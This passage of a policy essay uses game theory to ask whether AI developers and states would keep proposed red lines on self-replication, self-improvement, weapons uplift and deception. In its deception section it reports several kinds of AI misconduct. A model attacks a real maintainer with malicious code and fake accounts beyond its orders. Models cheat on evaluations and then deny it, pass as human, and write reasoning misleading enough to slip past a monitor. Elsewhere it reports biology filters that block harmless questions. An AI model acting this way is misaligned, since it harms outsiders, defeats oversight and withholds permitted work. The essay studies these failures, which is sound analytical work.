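T is the highest payoff in both rows because the developer that crosses alone gets the better product and some of its rival's customers. S is the lowest because the developer that complies loses those customers and is still exposed to the danger. Whether R is above P depends on the danger. If the ability to copy does little harm by itself, both developers prefer both selling capable systems to both holding back. In this example, complying is the better choice only when the expected harm from each system to each developer is above 7.

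Developers' own safety rules have moved away from this version of the red line. OpenAI once listed "self-replication with minimal human instruction" among its critical risks, and Anthropic originally treated autonomous replication as an ability that would trigger stronger safeguards. According to Air and colleagues, Anthropic downgraded it to a checkpoint in 2024 and dropped it from its safeguard thresholds in 2026, while OpenAI moved it to a research category that no longer holds up releases. Measured abilities rose sharply over the same period. The rule changes are consistent with the limit having become harder to keep, but the companies may also have decided that the ability is not very dangerous unless a model tends to use it.

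A developer can instead train its systems to refuse to copy themselves. This leaves the useful skills intact, so the developer gives up less than it would by removing them, but it doesn't satisfy a ban on the ability. Refusal training is also unreliable. In the Palisade tests, OpenAI's newest model refused more than half the time, but it succeeded in a third of the attempts it made.

### Systems that improve themselves

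Self-improvement speeds up a developer's progress towards its next system, whereas a runaway copy does not. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that by May 2026 its AI, Claude, was writing more than 80% of the code added to the company's software, up from the low single digits before February 2025. The amount of code added per engineer has also risen steeply. These figures suggest that even partial automation is worth a lot to a developer, although lines of code are a poor measure of scientific progress and the company is reporting on its own product. Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026) reports Anthropic's warning that AI could soon advance itself without human involvement.

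Suppose two developers get 10 each if both keep people in charge of research. A developer that fully automates its research gains 5 more, and a rival that holds back loses 5. Automating also risks a loss of control, which would hurt both equally. As in the RAND model, the expected loss is the same whether one developer automates or both do.

| Expected loss to each developer from loss of control | T | R | P | S | Game |
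|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 14 | 10 | 9 | −1 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 12 | 8 | 10 | 3 | −7 | Assurance game |

In the first row, T is higher than R because a lead of this size is worth more than the danger. P is lower than R because when both developers break the ban, they run the risk and neither gets ahead. In the second row, the danger outweighs the lead, but S is so low that a developer would have to be 83% sure its rival will comply before complying itself. The game is a deadlock when the expected loss is below 5 and an assurance game when it is above 10.

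The requirement for human approval makes these payoffs change over time. While people direct most of the research, asking them to approve an AI system's work adds little burden, and a company whose AI writes most of its code may be complying already. As AI systems take over more of the work, waiting for people to check it slows the research, so T rises relative to R just as the danger grows. Staff could also approve changes they hadn't read or didn't understand, and outsiders would struggle to tell this from real supervision. Nor does anyone know how much automation is too much, which weakens a pact further.

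### The version most likely to last

A ban on AI systems copying themselves onto computers without the owners' permission could best sustain itself if it applied to companies that keep their models' weights private. These companies have little to gain and a lot to lose from an escape, so they would have reason to comply even if nobody could punish a violation in time. This matters because replication can be very fast. In the Palisade tests each copy took 30 to 60 minutes, while the study puts the typical time organisations take to detect an intrusion at ten days. But this version of the ban would not stop a criminal from launching a model that someone else had published, so self-replicating AI could still spread even if every company kept the agreement.

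The ban on self-improvement needs enforcement unless developers come to expect to lose much more by breaking it than they could gain from a lead. The ban on the ability to self-replicate may not be worth enforcing if it mostly removes useful skills, though the case for enforcing it would be stronger if systems often copied themselves without being told to.

The favourable judgement about unauthorised copying depends on escapes being costly to the company responsible. Suppose a company's system escaped, but the company kept its customers, paid little compensation, and decided that better containment was not worth the money. If its rivals decided the same, even when they could expect others to contain their systems, companies would gain by crossing this line and would need penalties to make them comply.

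## The ban on help with weapons of mass destruction

The Beijing scientists' rule on weapons forbids AI that substantially increases the ability of "actors" to design weapons of mass destruction. An actor can be a terrorist group or a government, so compliance with the rule involves two games. In the first, developers and states decide whether to keep AI from helping terrorists. In the second, states decide whether to keep AI out of their own weapons programmes.

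### Keeping help from terrorists

Almost every government wants to keep weapons of mass destruction from terrorists. In 2004 the UN Security Council unanimously passed Resolution 1540, which requires all states to do so. After Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in May 2026, the US Treasury Secretary said that their governments would set up a protocol to keep AI models away from non-state actors. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, recommend that each side adopt safeguards because it wants them, without asking for anything in exchange. As a precedent, they cite Xi and Joe Biden's affirmation in 2024 that humans must control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Each government favoured that restraint for its own reasons, so the situation was a harmony game.

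Developers share the interest in preventing an attack, but safeguards can make their own models less useful. When Claude Fable 5 came out in June 2026, a filter diverted almost all biology questions to a weaker model, including harmless ones about symptoms and lab results. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the alternative was to delay the release for weeks or months while the company improved the filter. By August the company had cut the number of diverted questions by about 85%, but biologists still could not use the model for professional research or drug development. Training a model to refuse has a similar drawback. Beam, an open-weight model released in November 2026, refused or deflected 88.9% of harmful requests in the tests described in Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), but it also failed to answer 18.5% of harmless ones.

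Suppose two developers each earn 10. Safeguards cost a developer 1, and a developer without them takes customers worth 2 from a rival that has them. If either developer's model lacks safeguards, each developer expects to lose D from a terrorist attack. A second model without safeguards adds no danger, because a terrorist needs only one.

| Expected loss D to each developer | T | R | P | S | Game |
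|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 11.5 | 9 | 9.5 | 6.5 | Deadlock |
| 2 | 10 | 9 | 8 | 5 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 5 | 7 | 9 | 5 | 2 | Assurance game |

The game is a prisoner's dilemma when D is between 1, the cost of the safeguards, and 3, which is that cost plus the value of the customers at stake. If no customers switched developers, the game would change directly from deadlock to assurance as D increased. It never becomes a harmony game, however large D is, because a developer that expects its rival's model to be unprotected always saves 3 by dropping its own safeguards, which would no longer prevent anything.

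### Safeguards without a treaty

Two companies accepted these burdens in 2025, although no treaty required them to. In May, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 under a stricter set of protections, AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). Filters check questions and answers as people use the model and block a narrow class of help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. More than 100 security controls protect the model's weights from theft. Anthropic adopted these protections without having established that the model was dangerous enough to need them, and it accepted that they would moderately increase computing costs and wrongly block some questions.

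In July, OpenAI classified its ChatGPT agent as "High" in biological and chemical capability, which triggered the company's own stronger safeguards. The *ChatGPT agent system card* describes this as a precaution, since OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI then gave the reasoning version of GPT-5 the same classification.

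Both companies therefore complied before they were sure they had to. That fits an assurance game, but it also fits a game in which safeguards do very little harm to a leading company's business. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, described the range of biology questions that Fable blocked as sometimes comically broad, but still considered Fable the best model available. A company with the best product can annoy some customers without losing them, while one that is struggling to keep up is more likely to lose them to a rival with fewer restrictions.

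### How much AI helps a novice

The size of D depends partly on "uplift", meaning how much AI adds to what an attacker could do without it. The largest public laboratory trial found little uplift for novices. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with minimal laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt five tasks that resemble the steps in making a virus. Half had only the internet, while the rest could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI without the filters that block dangerous answers.

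Only 5.2% of the AI group completed the three core tasks, compared with 6.6% of the internet group. But the AI group made more partial progress, with more people reaching 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. In a pooled analysis, success on a typical task was an estimated 1.4 times as likely with AI, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

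AI made much more difference to work on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices biology questions and programming tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. Nearly 90% reported little difficulty in getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards. However, only 11% used Claude Opus 4, which had the ASL-3 protections, so this result mostly reflects weaker safeguards.

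In mid-2025, novices could get a good deal of expert knowledge from AI but still struggled to use it in the laboratory. Models have improved a lot since. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that biologists who tested Claude Mythos 5.1 gave its help a median rating of 2 on a scale from 0 to 4, meaning it saves an expert meaningful time. No expert had yet given any of the company's models a 4, the level of a world-leading specialist. Anthropic treats Mythos 5.1 as able to help people with basic technical training make known weapons, but says it isn't fully confident that the model can. Developers therefore have to choose safeguards without knowing D, and a company that estimates D at 2 faces a different game from one that estimates it at 5.

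### One unprotected model

Terrorists can choose which model to use, so the danger depends on the most useful model that will help them. Economists call this a weakest-link problem. Each party needs more confidence that each of the others will comply as the number of parties grows, as in the experiments where the lowest number chosen in a group set everyone's payoff. Open-weight models are the most likely weak link, because users can remove their safeguards.

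Suppose D is 5 in the earlier example, and a third developer has published an open-weight model that already creates some of that danger. If both original developers protect their models, they prevent only the remaining danger.

| Loss each developer already expects from the open model | T | R | P | S | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 9 | 5 | 2 | Assurance game |
| 3 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 2 | Prisoner's dilemma |
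| 5 | 7 | 4 | 5 | 2 | Deadlock |

Only R changes. The assurance game ends once the open model accounts for 2 of the 5, and at 4 the two developers no longer want even a binding agreement between themselves. They could lose their reason to comply even if they trusted each other completely. A lead over open models preserves some of that reason, since a more capable model would add danger if it were unprotected, but less of it remains as open models catch up.

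Open models already contain a lot of relevant biological knowledge. Reflection AI tested 13 of them, including its own, on questions about laboratory work with dangerous human pathogens. The models scored between 48% and 61%, and a score of 31% is enough to beat the median expert. Their safeguards varied much more. Given 398 high-risk biology requests that a model should refuse, Muse Glimmer refused 77.1%, Beam 64.6% and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B 61.3%. None of the other ten refused more than 35.9%. Those ten included Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra as well as Chinese models such as Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, so weak safeguards are not limited to Chinese models.

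On this test, Beam answered 97.2% of the harmless biology questions, and the other models answered between 97.7% and 100%. Developers of permissive models could therefore have made them refuse many more dangerous requests without turning away many legitimate users. But this would have prevented little misuse, since an attacker could retrain the model or download another.

Reflection AI also compared Beam with Kimi K3 in a small trial. Twenty people without a science background had five hours to write a plan for reconstructing a dangerous virus, and ten used each model. Nine of the ten Beam users and eight of the ten Kimi users scored zero. The Kimi group averaged 6.6 points and the Beam group 0.4. This difference was mainly due to one Kimi user who scored 56, and it was not statistically significant. The company concluded that neither model gives novices material help. However, the trial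 had no group working without an AI model, so it could not measure how much either model helped.

The company used the trial to help decide whether to release Beam. It considered Beam's marginal risk, which is the risk the model would add beyond that of models people could already download. The same reasoning applies in the third row of the table, where holding back prevents nothing. But each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. Ten releases that were each 5% more dangerous than the one before would raise the danger by 63%, even though each increase might look unimportant by itself.

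A pact to protect only closed models would not address this problem, and governments may not be willing to go further. MacCarthy and Schonander regard the security of open models as an unsolved technical problem that the United States and China should study together. But they advise the United States not to press China to restrict such models, because China would see this as an attempt to hold back its AI industry. The US government also encourages open models for their "geostrategic value". Both countries want to stop terrorists, but each gains influence when the rest of the world builds on its models, so states too can be in a prisoner's dilemma over open weights.

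### Whether liability is enough

One reply is that developers already have enough reason to comply. A company whose model helped to cause a massacre would face lawsuits, new regulation and the loss of its customers, and it may recognize this without a treaty. These risks could explain why Anthropic and OpenAI acted as they did in 2025. In the payoff tables, a company that expects such losses from an attack has a higher D.

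But a company can't lose more than it has. Suppose that safeguards cost $50 million a year and cut the yearly chance of an attack by 0.1 percentage points, and that the attack would do $1 trillion of harm. The safeguards are worth $1 billion a year to society. A company with $20 billion in assets would lose at most $20 million a year on average by going without them, so it would save money by taking the risk. Compulsory insurance could close part of this gap, if any insurer would cover such a loss.

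Liability also works worst against the developers with the weakest safeguards. A company that runs its model on its own computers can keep records of what people asked. Someone who runs a downloaded model at home leaves no such record, so victims may never learn which model the attacker used. Even if they did, its developer could argue that another open model would have given the same help. Legal and reputational pressure therefore falls mainly on large companies with paying customers, which also have the strongest safeguards.

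### Weapons that states make for themselves

States that keep AI from terrorists may still want its help with their own weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, and the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, already ban states from developing those weapons, whatever tools they use. Some experts at the London meeting wanted to base the AI red line on these treaties, through court rulings that apply them to AI, instead of negotiating a new and possibly weaker one. But The Future Society also reports that the strategic value of such weapons gives states strong reasons not to restrain themselves. Nuclear weapons are a harder case because the Non-Proliferation Treaty accepts that five states have them and does not restrict the software those states use to design them.

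Suppose that a weapons programme costs a state 3, counting money, accidents and the risk that its knowledge will spread, and that a rival's weapon does it 5 of harm. Mutual restraint is worth 0. The game then depends on how much the state values having the weapon itself:

| Value if the rival has none | Value if the rival has one | T | R | P | S | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −2 | 0 | −7 | −5 | Harmony game |
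| 2 | 4 | −1 | 0 | −4 | −5 | Assurance game |
| 5 | 4 | 2 | 0 | −4 | −5 | Prisoner's dilemma |

The United States behaved like the state in the first row in 1969, when President Richard Nixon ended its biological weapons programme without waiting for the Soviet Union to do the same. Germ weapons were unpredictable and added little to the power of a state with nuclear arms, and poorer countries might learn from American research how to make a cheap weapon of mass destruction. The United States was therefore better off without the programme even if the Soviet Union kept its own. But Nixon gave up only the first use of chemical weapons, and the United States did not finish destroying its stockpile until 2023, under the Chemical Weapons Convention. The 1969 decision is thus good evidence that a state will give up a weapon it hardly values, but weak evidence about one it considers useful.

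The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972, then secretly expanded its biological weapons programme until it employed tens of thousands of people. The treaty did not provide for inspections. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Moscow did not admit the truth until 1992.

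This looks like a prisoner's dilemma. But Ken Alibek, a senior official in the programme who later moved to the United States, recalled believing that the Americans had a secret programme too, until he visited their former weapons sites in 1991. If Soviet leaders also believed this, they may have been in the second row, and earlier inspections of American sites could have removed one of their reasons to cheat. If they instead wanted a weapon that the Americans lacked, only a penalty would have helped.

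Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, inspectors visit declared military and industrial sites, and by 2023 they had confirmed the destruction of all declared stockpiles, more than 72,000 tonnes. Members can also demand a surprise inspection of another member, though none ever has. Syria joined in 2013 and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, but investigators later concluded that its air force had used sarin and chlorine in 2017. The other members suspended its voting rights in 2021. Investigators had detected the violation, but a penalty this small could hardly outweigh what a government at war hoped to gain.

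Negotiators also tried to add inspections to the biological weapons treaty, until the United States rejected their draft in 2001. It argued that inspections would not catch cheats and would expose secrets of its defensive research and its drug companies. AI makes cheating even harder to detect, because design work on a computer leaves no stockpile and the same model can help with vaccines, some of which are made by growing the pathogen they protect against. Inspectors would be more likely to find the laboratories and factories that turn a design into a weapon than to prove how a state had used its AI.

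AI could also change whether these weapons are worth building. In the first row of the table, the state holds back because the programme costs more than the weapon is worth. If AI cut that cost from 3 to 0.5, T would rise to 0.5 and P to −4.5, and the harmony game would become a prisoner's dilemma. Making the weapons more predictable would have a similar effect, because it would raise their value.

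It remains unclear how close this is. Anthropic judged in June 2026 that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In September, it found that Mythos 5.1 still had too few original ideas and too little strategic judgement to replace the rare experts needed for new kinds of weapon. In explaining its filters, Anthropic notes that US intelligence agencies believe several states probably have active offensive biological and chemical programmes. Those filters would not stop a state with its own AI developers, which could train a model without them.

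## The ban on deception

The Beijing scientists want to stop AI systems from misleading their designers or regulators about the other red lines, while the Global Call for AI Red Lines proposes to stop chatbots from passing as human. Developers have different reasons to comply with the two rules, because a company is a victim when its own model misleads it but may profit when the model misleads somebody else.

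### Who loses and who gains

Suppose two companies, or two states, get 10 each if neither's AI deceives anyone. Let a be what a party gains by crossing the red line, net of its own losses, and let b be what the other party loses. Then T = 10 + a, R = 10, P = 10 + a − b and S = 10 − b. The game is a harmony game if a is negative, a prisoner's dilemma if a is positive but smaller than b, and deadlock if a is larger than b. The numbers here are only illustrative:

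| Victim | Example | a | b | T | R | P | S | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | A research agent cheats on a task and reports success | −2 | 3 | 8 | 10 | 5 | 7 | Harmony game |
| Customers | A service chatbot claims to be a person | 2 | 4 | 12 | 10 | 8 | 6 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| Voters | A campaign's AI invents a scandal about an opponent | 4 | 6 | 14 | 10 | 8 | 4 | Prisoner's dilemma |
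| A negotiating partner | A buyer's AI agent invents a competing offer | 1 | 3 | 11 | 10 | 8 | 7 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| A wartime enemy | Fake radio traffic hides an attack | 5 | 6 | 15 | 10 | 9 | 4 | Prisoner's dilemma |

In the first row, the developer saves 2 by skipping prevention but then loses 4 through wasted research and bad decisions caused by the deceptive model. The rival loses 3 because the scandal damages trust in the whole industry. If skipping prevention saved 5 instead of 2, the developer would end up 1 better off, and this game too would be a prisoner's dilemma.

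Customers and voters are not players in these games, so the payoffs don't include their losses. If a deceptive chatbot increases sales by persuading people to buy things they didn't need, rather than by taking sales from a rival, b may be smaller than a. Both companies would then prefer that both deceive, and neither would want a pact against deception.

Deceiving an enemy is a special case because the laws of war permit some ruses, including mock operations and false information. A government is unlikely to promise that its military AI will be truthful to an enemy, so a ban that covered wartime deception might fail for reasons unrelated to chatbots.

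The Beijing rule covers deception of both designers and regulators, although a developer may only want to prevent the first. If a model appears safer than it is, its developer needs to know in order to fix it. But the developer might get to release the model sooner if the regulator never found out.

### Chatbots, sales and votes

A company can easily make a chatbot hide that it is an AI. For UK AISI's *RealityTest*, published in June 2026, researchers collected 3,152 questions that people might ask to find out whether they were talking to a machine, and tried them on 17 text models and six speech models. When asked directly, the text models admitted to being AI between 8% and 92% of the time, depending on the model. A one-sentence instruction of the kind a company can give its chatbot cut disclosure to between 3% and 27%. Wynne's *Is This a Bot?* tested eight leading models, and all of them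 hid being AI when told to. Seven also claimed to be human without being told to if the task rewarded it.

These tests show that crossing the red line takes little effort, but not that it brings a benefit. El and Zou (2025) come closer to measuring the benefit in *Moloch's Bargain*. They trained two small open-weight models to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users, and checked how often the models' messages were misleading before and after training. The next table gives the results for one of their two training methods. A gain of 5.9 means the trained model won 55.9% of its contests with the original.

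| Setting | Model | Gain (percentage points) | Misleading messages before | Misleading messages after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Llama | 5.9 | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Sales | Qwen | 0.5 | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Elections | Llama | 4.9 | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Elections | Qwen | 3.0 | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Social media | Llama | 2.4 | 7.8% | 5.5% |
| Social media | Qwen | 7.5 | 1.7% | 4.8% |

In five of the six cases, success and deception rose together, even though the researchers had told the models to stay truthful. But only 2.6% of Llama's sales pitches were misleading, so even if every one of those won purely by misleading the customer, deception would explain less than half of Llama's gain in sales. On social media, Llama became more successful while misleading people less. The study is therefore better evidence that competition can produce deception as a side effect than that deception wins customers. *Lies,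 Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) had warned that companies have reason to train models for sales and customer retention, and that this training could teach the models to deceive.

### Deception that nobody ordered

A developer can therefore cross this red line without choosing to, but it does choose how much to spend on prevention and whether to release a model it has doubts about.

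Suppose two developers each have a finished model worth 10 to them, and each believes there is some chance its model will deceive people in harmful ways. Releasing a model that does so would cost its developer 20. Complying with the ban means holding the model back for more work, which costs 1. A developer that waits while its rival releases also loses 3 worth of customers to the rival.

| Chance that the model is deceptive | T | R | P | S | Game |
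|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 12.4 | 9 | 9.4 | 6 | Deadlock |
| 10% | 11 | 9 | 8 | 6 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 30% | 7 | 9 | 4 | 6 | Harmony game |

The game is a prisoner's dilemma when the chance is between 5% and 20%. Above 20%, a developer does best to wait whatever its rival does. At 30%, it would pay up to 2 for extra training that cut the chance to 10%, because releasing the model would then earn it 2 more than waiting. This figure excludes any benefit to the public.

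But developers act on their estimates of the chance. If the true chance is 30% but a developer estimates 3% from its tests, the developer will release the model even though it would have been better off waiting. So even in a harmony game, players may not comply if they misjudge their own products.

Something like this may have happened with Claude Mythos 5. Before its release in June 2026, Anthropic judged its behaviour roughly comparable to that of an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.8. In a July cybersecurity exercise, UK AISI had Mythos 5 try to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The testers deliberately left internet access on and switched off the usual cyber safeguards. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs.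 UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) describes the worst case, in which the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that a human rejected the code, and investigators found no real-world harm.

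In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the incident without internet access. They added up to 16 clarifications to the model's notes, including that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 runs with all 16 clarifications, although it usually said, when asked separately, that attacking would harm a real person. When the notes also contained an explicit order not to attack, it still attacked in three of 25 runs.

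The same researchers then tested eight models on 100 simulated exercises. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, and the main reason its written reasoning gave when it did not:

| Model | Attempted delivery | Main reason for not attacking |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
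| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

These figures measure attacks, so they can understate deception. Opus 4.8, for example, created a fake identity in 27% of its runs. It also often ran out of room, so longer runs might have produced more attacks. The result for GPT-6 Astra is hard to interpret because in 89% of runs it reasoned that the responses it received were fabricated. The zero for GPT-5.5 is less reassuring than the one for Opus 5.5, since a model that stops mainly because of obstacles might go further when there are fewer.

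Newer Anthropic models did much better than Mythos 5, but they also recognised more often that their conduct was being tested, so Järviniemi and colleagues can't say how much of the improvement is real. A second set of tests makes its size even less certain. In September, Anthropic published an assessment of four similar incidents in its own cyber evaluations and recreated one of them in simulation. Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions about 80% of the time, while Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. The two newer models scored 1% or less in one simulation and about 30% in another, so neither figure reliably predicts what they would do elsewhere.

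The causes are also uncertain. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training has favoured models that reason their way to whatever conclusion lets them finish the task, but they had no access to the training data. Anthropic, which did have access, found no single cause. It did find that more alignment training reduced biased reasoning, so spending on prevention seems to help. The problem also appears outside cybersecurity tests. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes leading models assisting fraud and mislabelling in experiments.

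Developers sometimes hold back a doubtful model. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company paused internal use of a model built for long tasks after it failed in ways that existing tests had missed. OpenAI restored limited access after adding new tests and monitoring. An OpenAI employee whom thezvi quotes said the pause came "at expense to internal acceleration", which is the cost of waiting in the table above. Waiting until no doubt remains may be impossible. *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, by the American security think tank IST, quotes Anthropic as saying that reckless and deceptive behaviours in the final version of Mythos Preview "do not appear to be completely absent".

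### Violations that are hard to see

A developer that agrees to keep people in charge of its research knows whether it is doing so. But a developer that promises in good faith that its model is honest may be wrong, so its rival has to judge both the developer's sincerity and its ability to test the model.

Asking a model whether it cheated is not a reliable test. UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* found that every model tested tried to cheat at least some of the time, by going outside the task's scope or breaking its rules. When researchers asked afterwards, the models did not consistently admit it, and they described their behaviour as wrong less than half the time. Automated monitors can also fail. Anthropic found that a new monitor that reads a model's reasoning caught the other incidents it studied but would have missed the one involving Mythos 5, because the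 reasoning was misleading. Anthropic's blocking monitors, which work while a model is running, reliably caught such behaviour.

Some of the evidence is more encouraging. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested whether four models would sabotage safety research and found no confirmed case. Anthropic found no attempt by its models to conceal their actions in the four incidents. Such findings are stronger evidence when a deceptive model would probably have failed the test.

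Weak detection is a problem in both games. In an assurance game, a clean report adds little to a party's confidence that its rival is complying. In a prisoner's dilemma, the authority has to make the penalty very large, because it will rarely get to impose it. The next table shows both effects, for a party that starts out 50% sure of its rival and for a company that would gain 2 by deceiving customers:

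| Chance of detecting a violation | Confidence after a clean report | Penalty must be above |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 67% | 4 |
| 20% | 56% | 10 |
| 5% | 51% | 40 |

Late detection does further damage, because a violator can build up a lead before its rival responds.

Large penalties can also discourage developers from looking for deception. Anthropic found three of its incidents by searching about 141,000 records of test runs, and a fourth after noticing that the search had missed some. It then searched roughly 481 million records and found nothing else as serious. A company that expected a heavy fine for every discovery might choose not to search. Lighter penalties for self-reported violations would reduce this problem, but would also weaken the incentive to prevent violations.

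The ban on chatbots that pass as human is much easier to check. An inspector can pose as a customer and ask whether they are talking to an AI. In the *RealityTest* results, no model instructed to hide its identity admitted to being AI more than 27% of the time. If its answers are independent, such a chatbot has at most a 2% chance of answering honestly three times in a row. The inspector still needs company records to show that the answers came from a machine, because a human employee would also claim to be human. But the inspector doesn't need to prove who caused the false answer if the rule holds the company responsible either way.

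However, inspectors should not rely on one standard question. Only 31% of the people in the UK AISI study asked directly whether they were talking to an AI, and the wording of the question affected the answers more than the choice of model did.

### Whether customers punish dishonest products

One reply is that the market already enforces honesty. If a coding agent falsely reports that it has fixed a fault, the business that bought the agent will probably find out when the program fails, and may change suppliers. The developer loses along with its customer, so the game is close to the harmony game in the first row of the opening table.

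This pressure depends on customers finding out. If a company gains 2 by deceiving people and would lose 20 in future business when exposed, the threat deters it only if the chance of exposure is above 10%. Someone who believes that a chatbot is a person has no reason to complain. El and Zou also asked people to compare sales pitches from the trained Llama model with pitches from the original. People preferred the trained model's pitches in 520 of 925 comparisons, although those pitches were slightly more likely to be misleading. The participants may have liked the better writing, but the result is not evidence that they punished the extra deception.

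Customers can punish a deceptive company by leaving only if a rival offers what they need without deceiving them too. A company that expects to sell to each customer only once has less to lose by angering them, unless they warn others.

Customers can even push developers toward deception, because the person a chatbot deceives is often not the one paying for it. A retailer that wants its chatbot to pass as a person is a customer of the AI developer, and may leave if the model tells shoppers it is an AI. Political campaigns and armed forces that want to mislead people are also customers, and would give their business to a developer whose model deceives on request.

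## What developers and governments reveal by their conduct

In 2026 the heads of several AI companies said the industry should slow down, provided their rivals did too. Companies would say this in both an assurance game and a prisoner's dilemma, so their conduct once rivals slow down is better evidence of which game they are in.

### A test for conditional offers

A company in an assurance game says "I will stop if you stop" because it would. A company in a prisoner's dilemma has reason to say the same, because it prefers mutual restraint to an open race and would gain even more if the offer persuaded its rivals to stop while it carried on. The two behave differently only when they are sure their rivals have stopped. The company in the assurance game then stops too, while the one in the prisoner's dilemma carries on unless someone would punish it.

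| Conduct | Harmony game | Assurance game | Prisoner's dilemma | Deadlock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offers to stop if its rivals do | Yes | Yes | Yes | Perhaps, as a bluff |
| Stops while it expects its rivals to carry on | Yes | No | No | No |
| Wants a pact that an authority will enforce | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Stops once it is sure that its rivals have, with no penalty | Yes | Yes | No | No |

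Only the last row distinguishes an assurance game from a prisoner's dilemma. A company that asks the government to bind everyone may sincerely want that and still intend to cheat on a voluntary agreement.

A company in an assurance game, like one in a prisoner's dilemma, would not slow down alone, and it would ask for assurance that its rivals would slow down too. Journalists and analysts often mislabel this behavior as a prisoner's dilemma. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported a consensus that no company could risk slowing down alone. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, Connor Martin also sees a kind of prisoner's dilemma, in which neither Anthropic nor OpenAI wants to slow down without assurance that the other won't take advantage.

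Passing the test would still leave some doubt about a company's motives. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms that would race if they could choose only once can hold back when each sees the other's progress and can respond. A company that stopped after its rivals did might therefore have stopped only because they could start again if it kept going.

### What the companies offered

In June, Anthropic called for a way to slow or pause development if AI systems began improving themselves faster than society could manage. It also warned that a slowdown by one company could backfire if less careful developers kept going, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic calls for plan to pause AI development* (2026).

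Employees of rival companies then appealed jointly to the US government. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), published in July, asks it to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Early signatories included Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, according to *More than 1,200 AI workers are asking for Washington's help* (Nolan, 2026). The statement says that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, but it doesn't commit anyone to slowing down.

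John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed the statement because it "helps establish common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms". It probably did, but the companies learned only that senior people at other companies were worried, not that those companies would hold back. OpenAI's response, which Mowshowitz quotes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, placed the need for pacing "at some point in the future".

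Amodei went further in September. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that AI was already speeding up its own development, and that a recent incident at OpenAI, in which a group of AI agents attacked targets they had no instructions to attack, could have been catastrophic with more capable agents. The essay sets out three steps, each with its own condition:

- Outside evaluators work inside each company with access like an employee's. Anthropic committed to this unconditionally.
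- AI companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of unchecked progress. This depends on the other companies, and on government support, because some forms of coordination are legally difficult.
- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Within a day, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells AI chips, had dissented two days earlier (Parekh, 2026, *‘All Together Now’ in AI*). Altman also said that safety concerns would delay OpenAI's sale of shares to the public.

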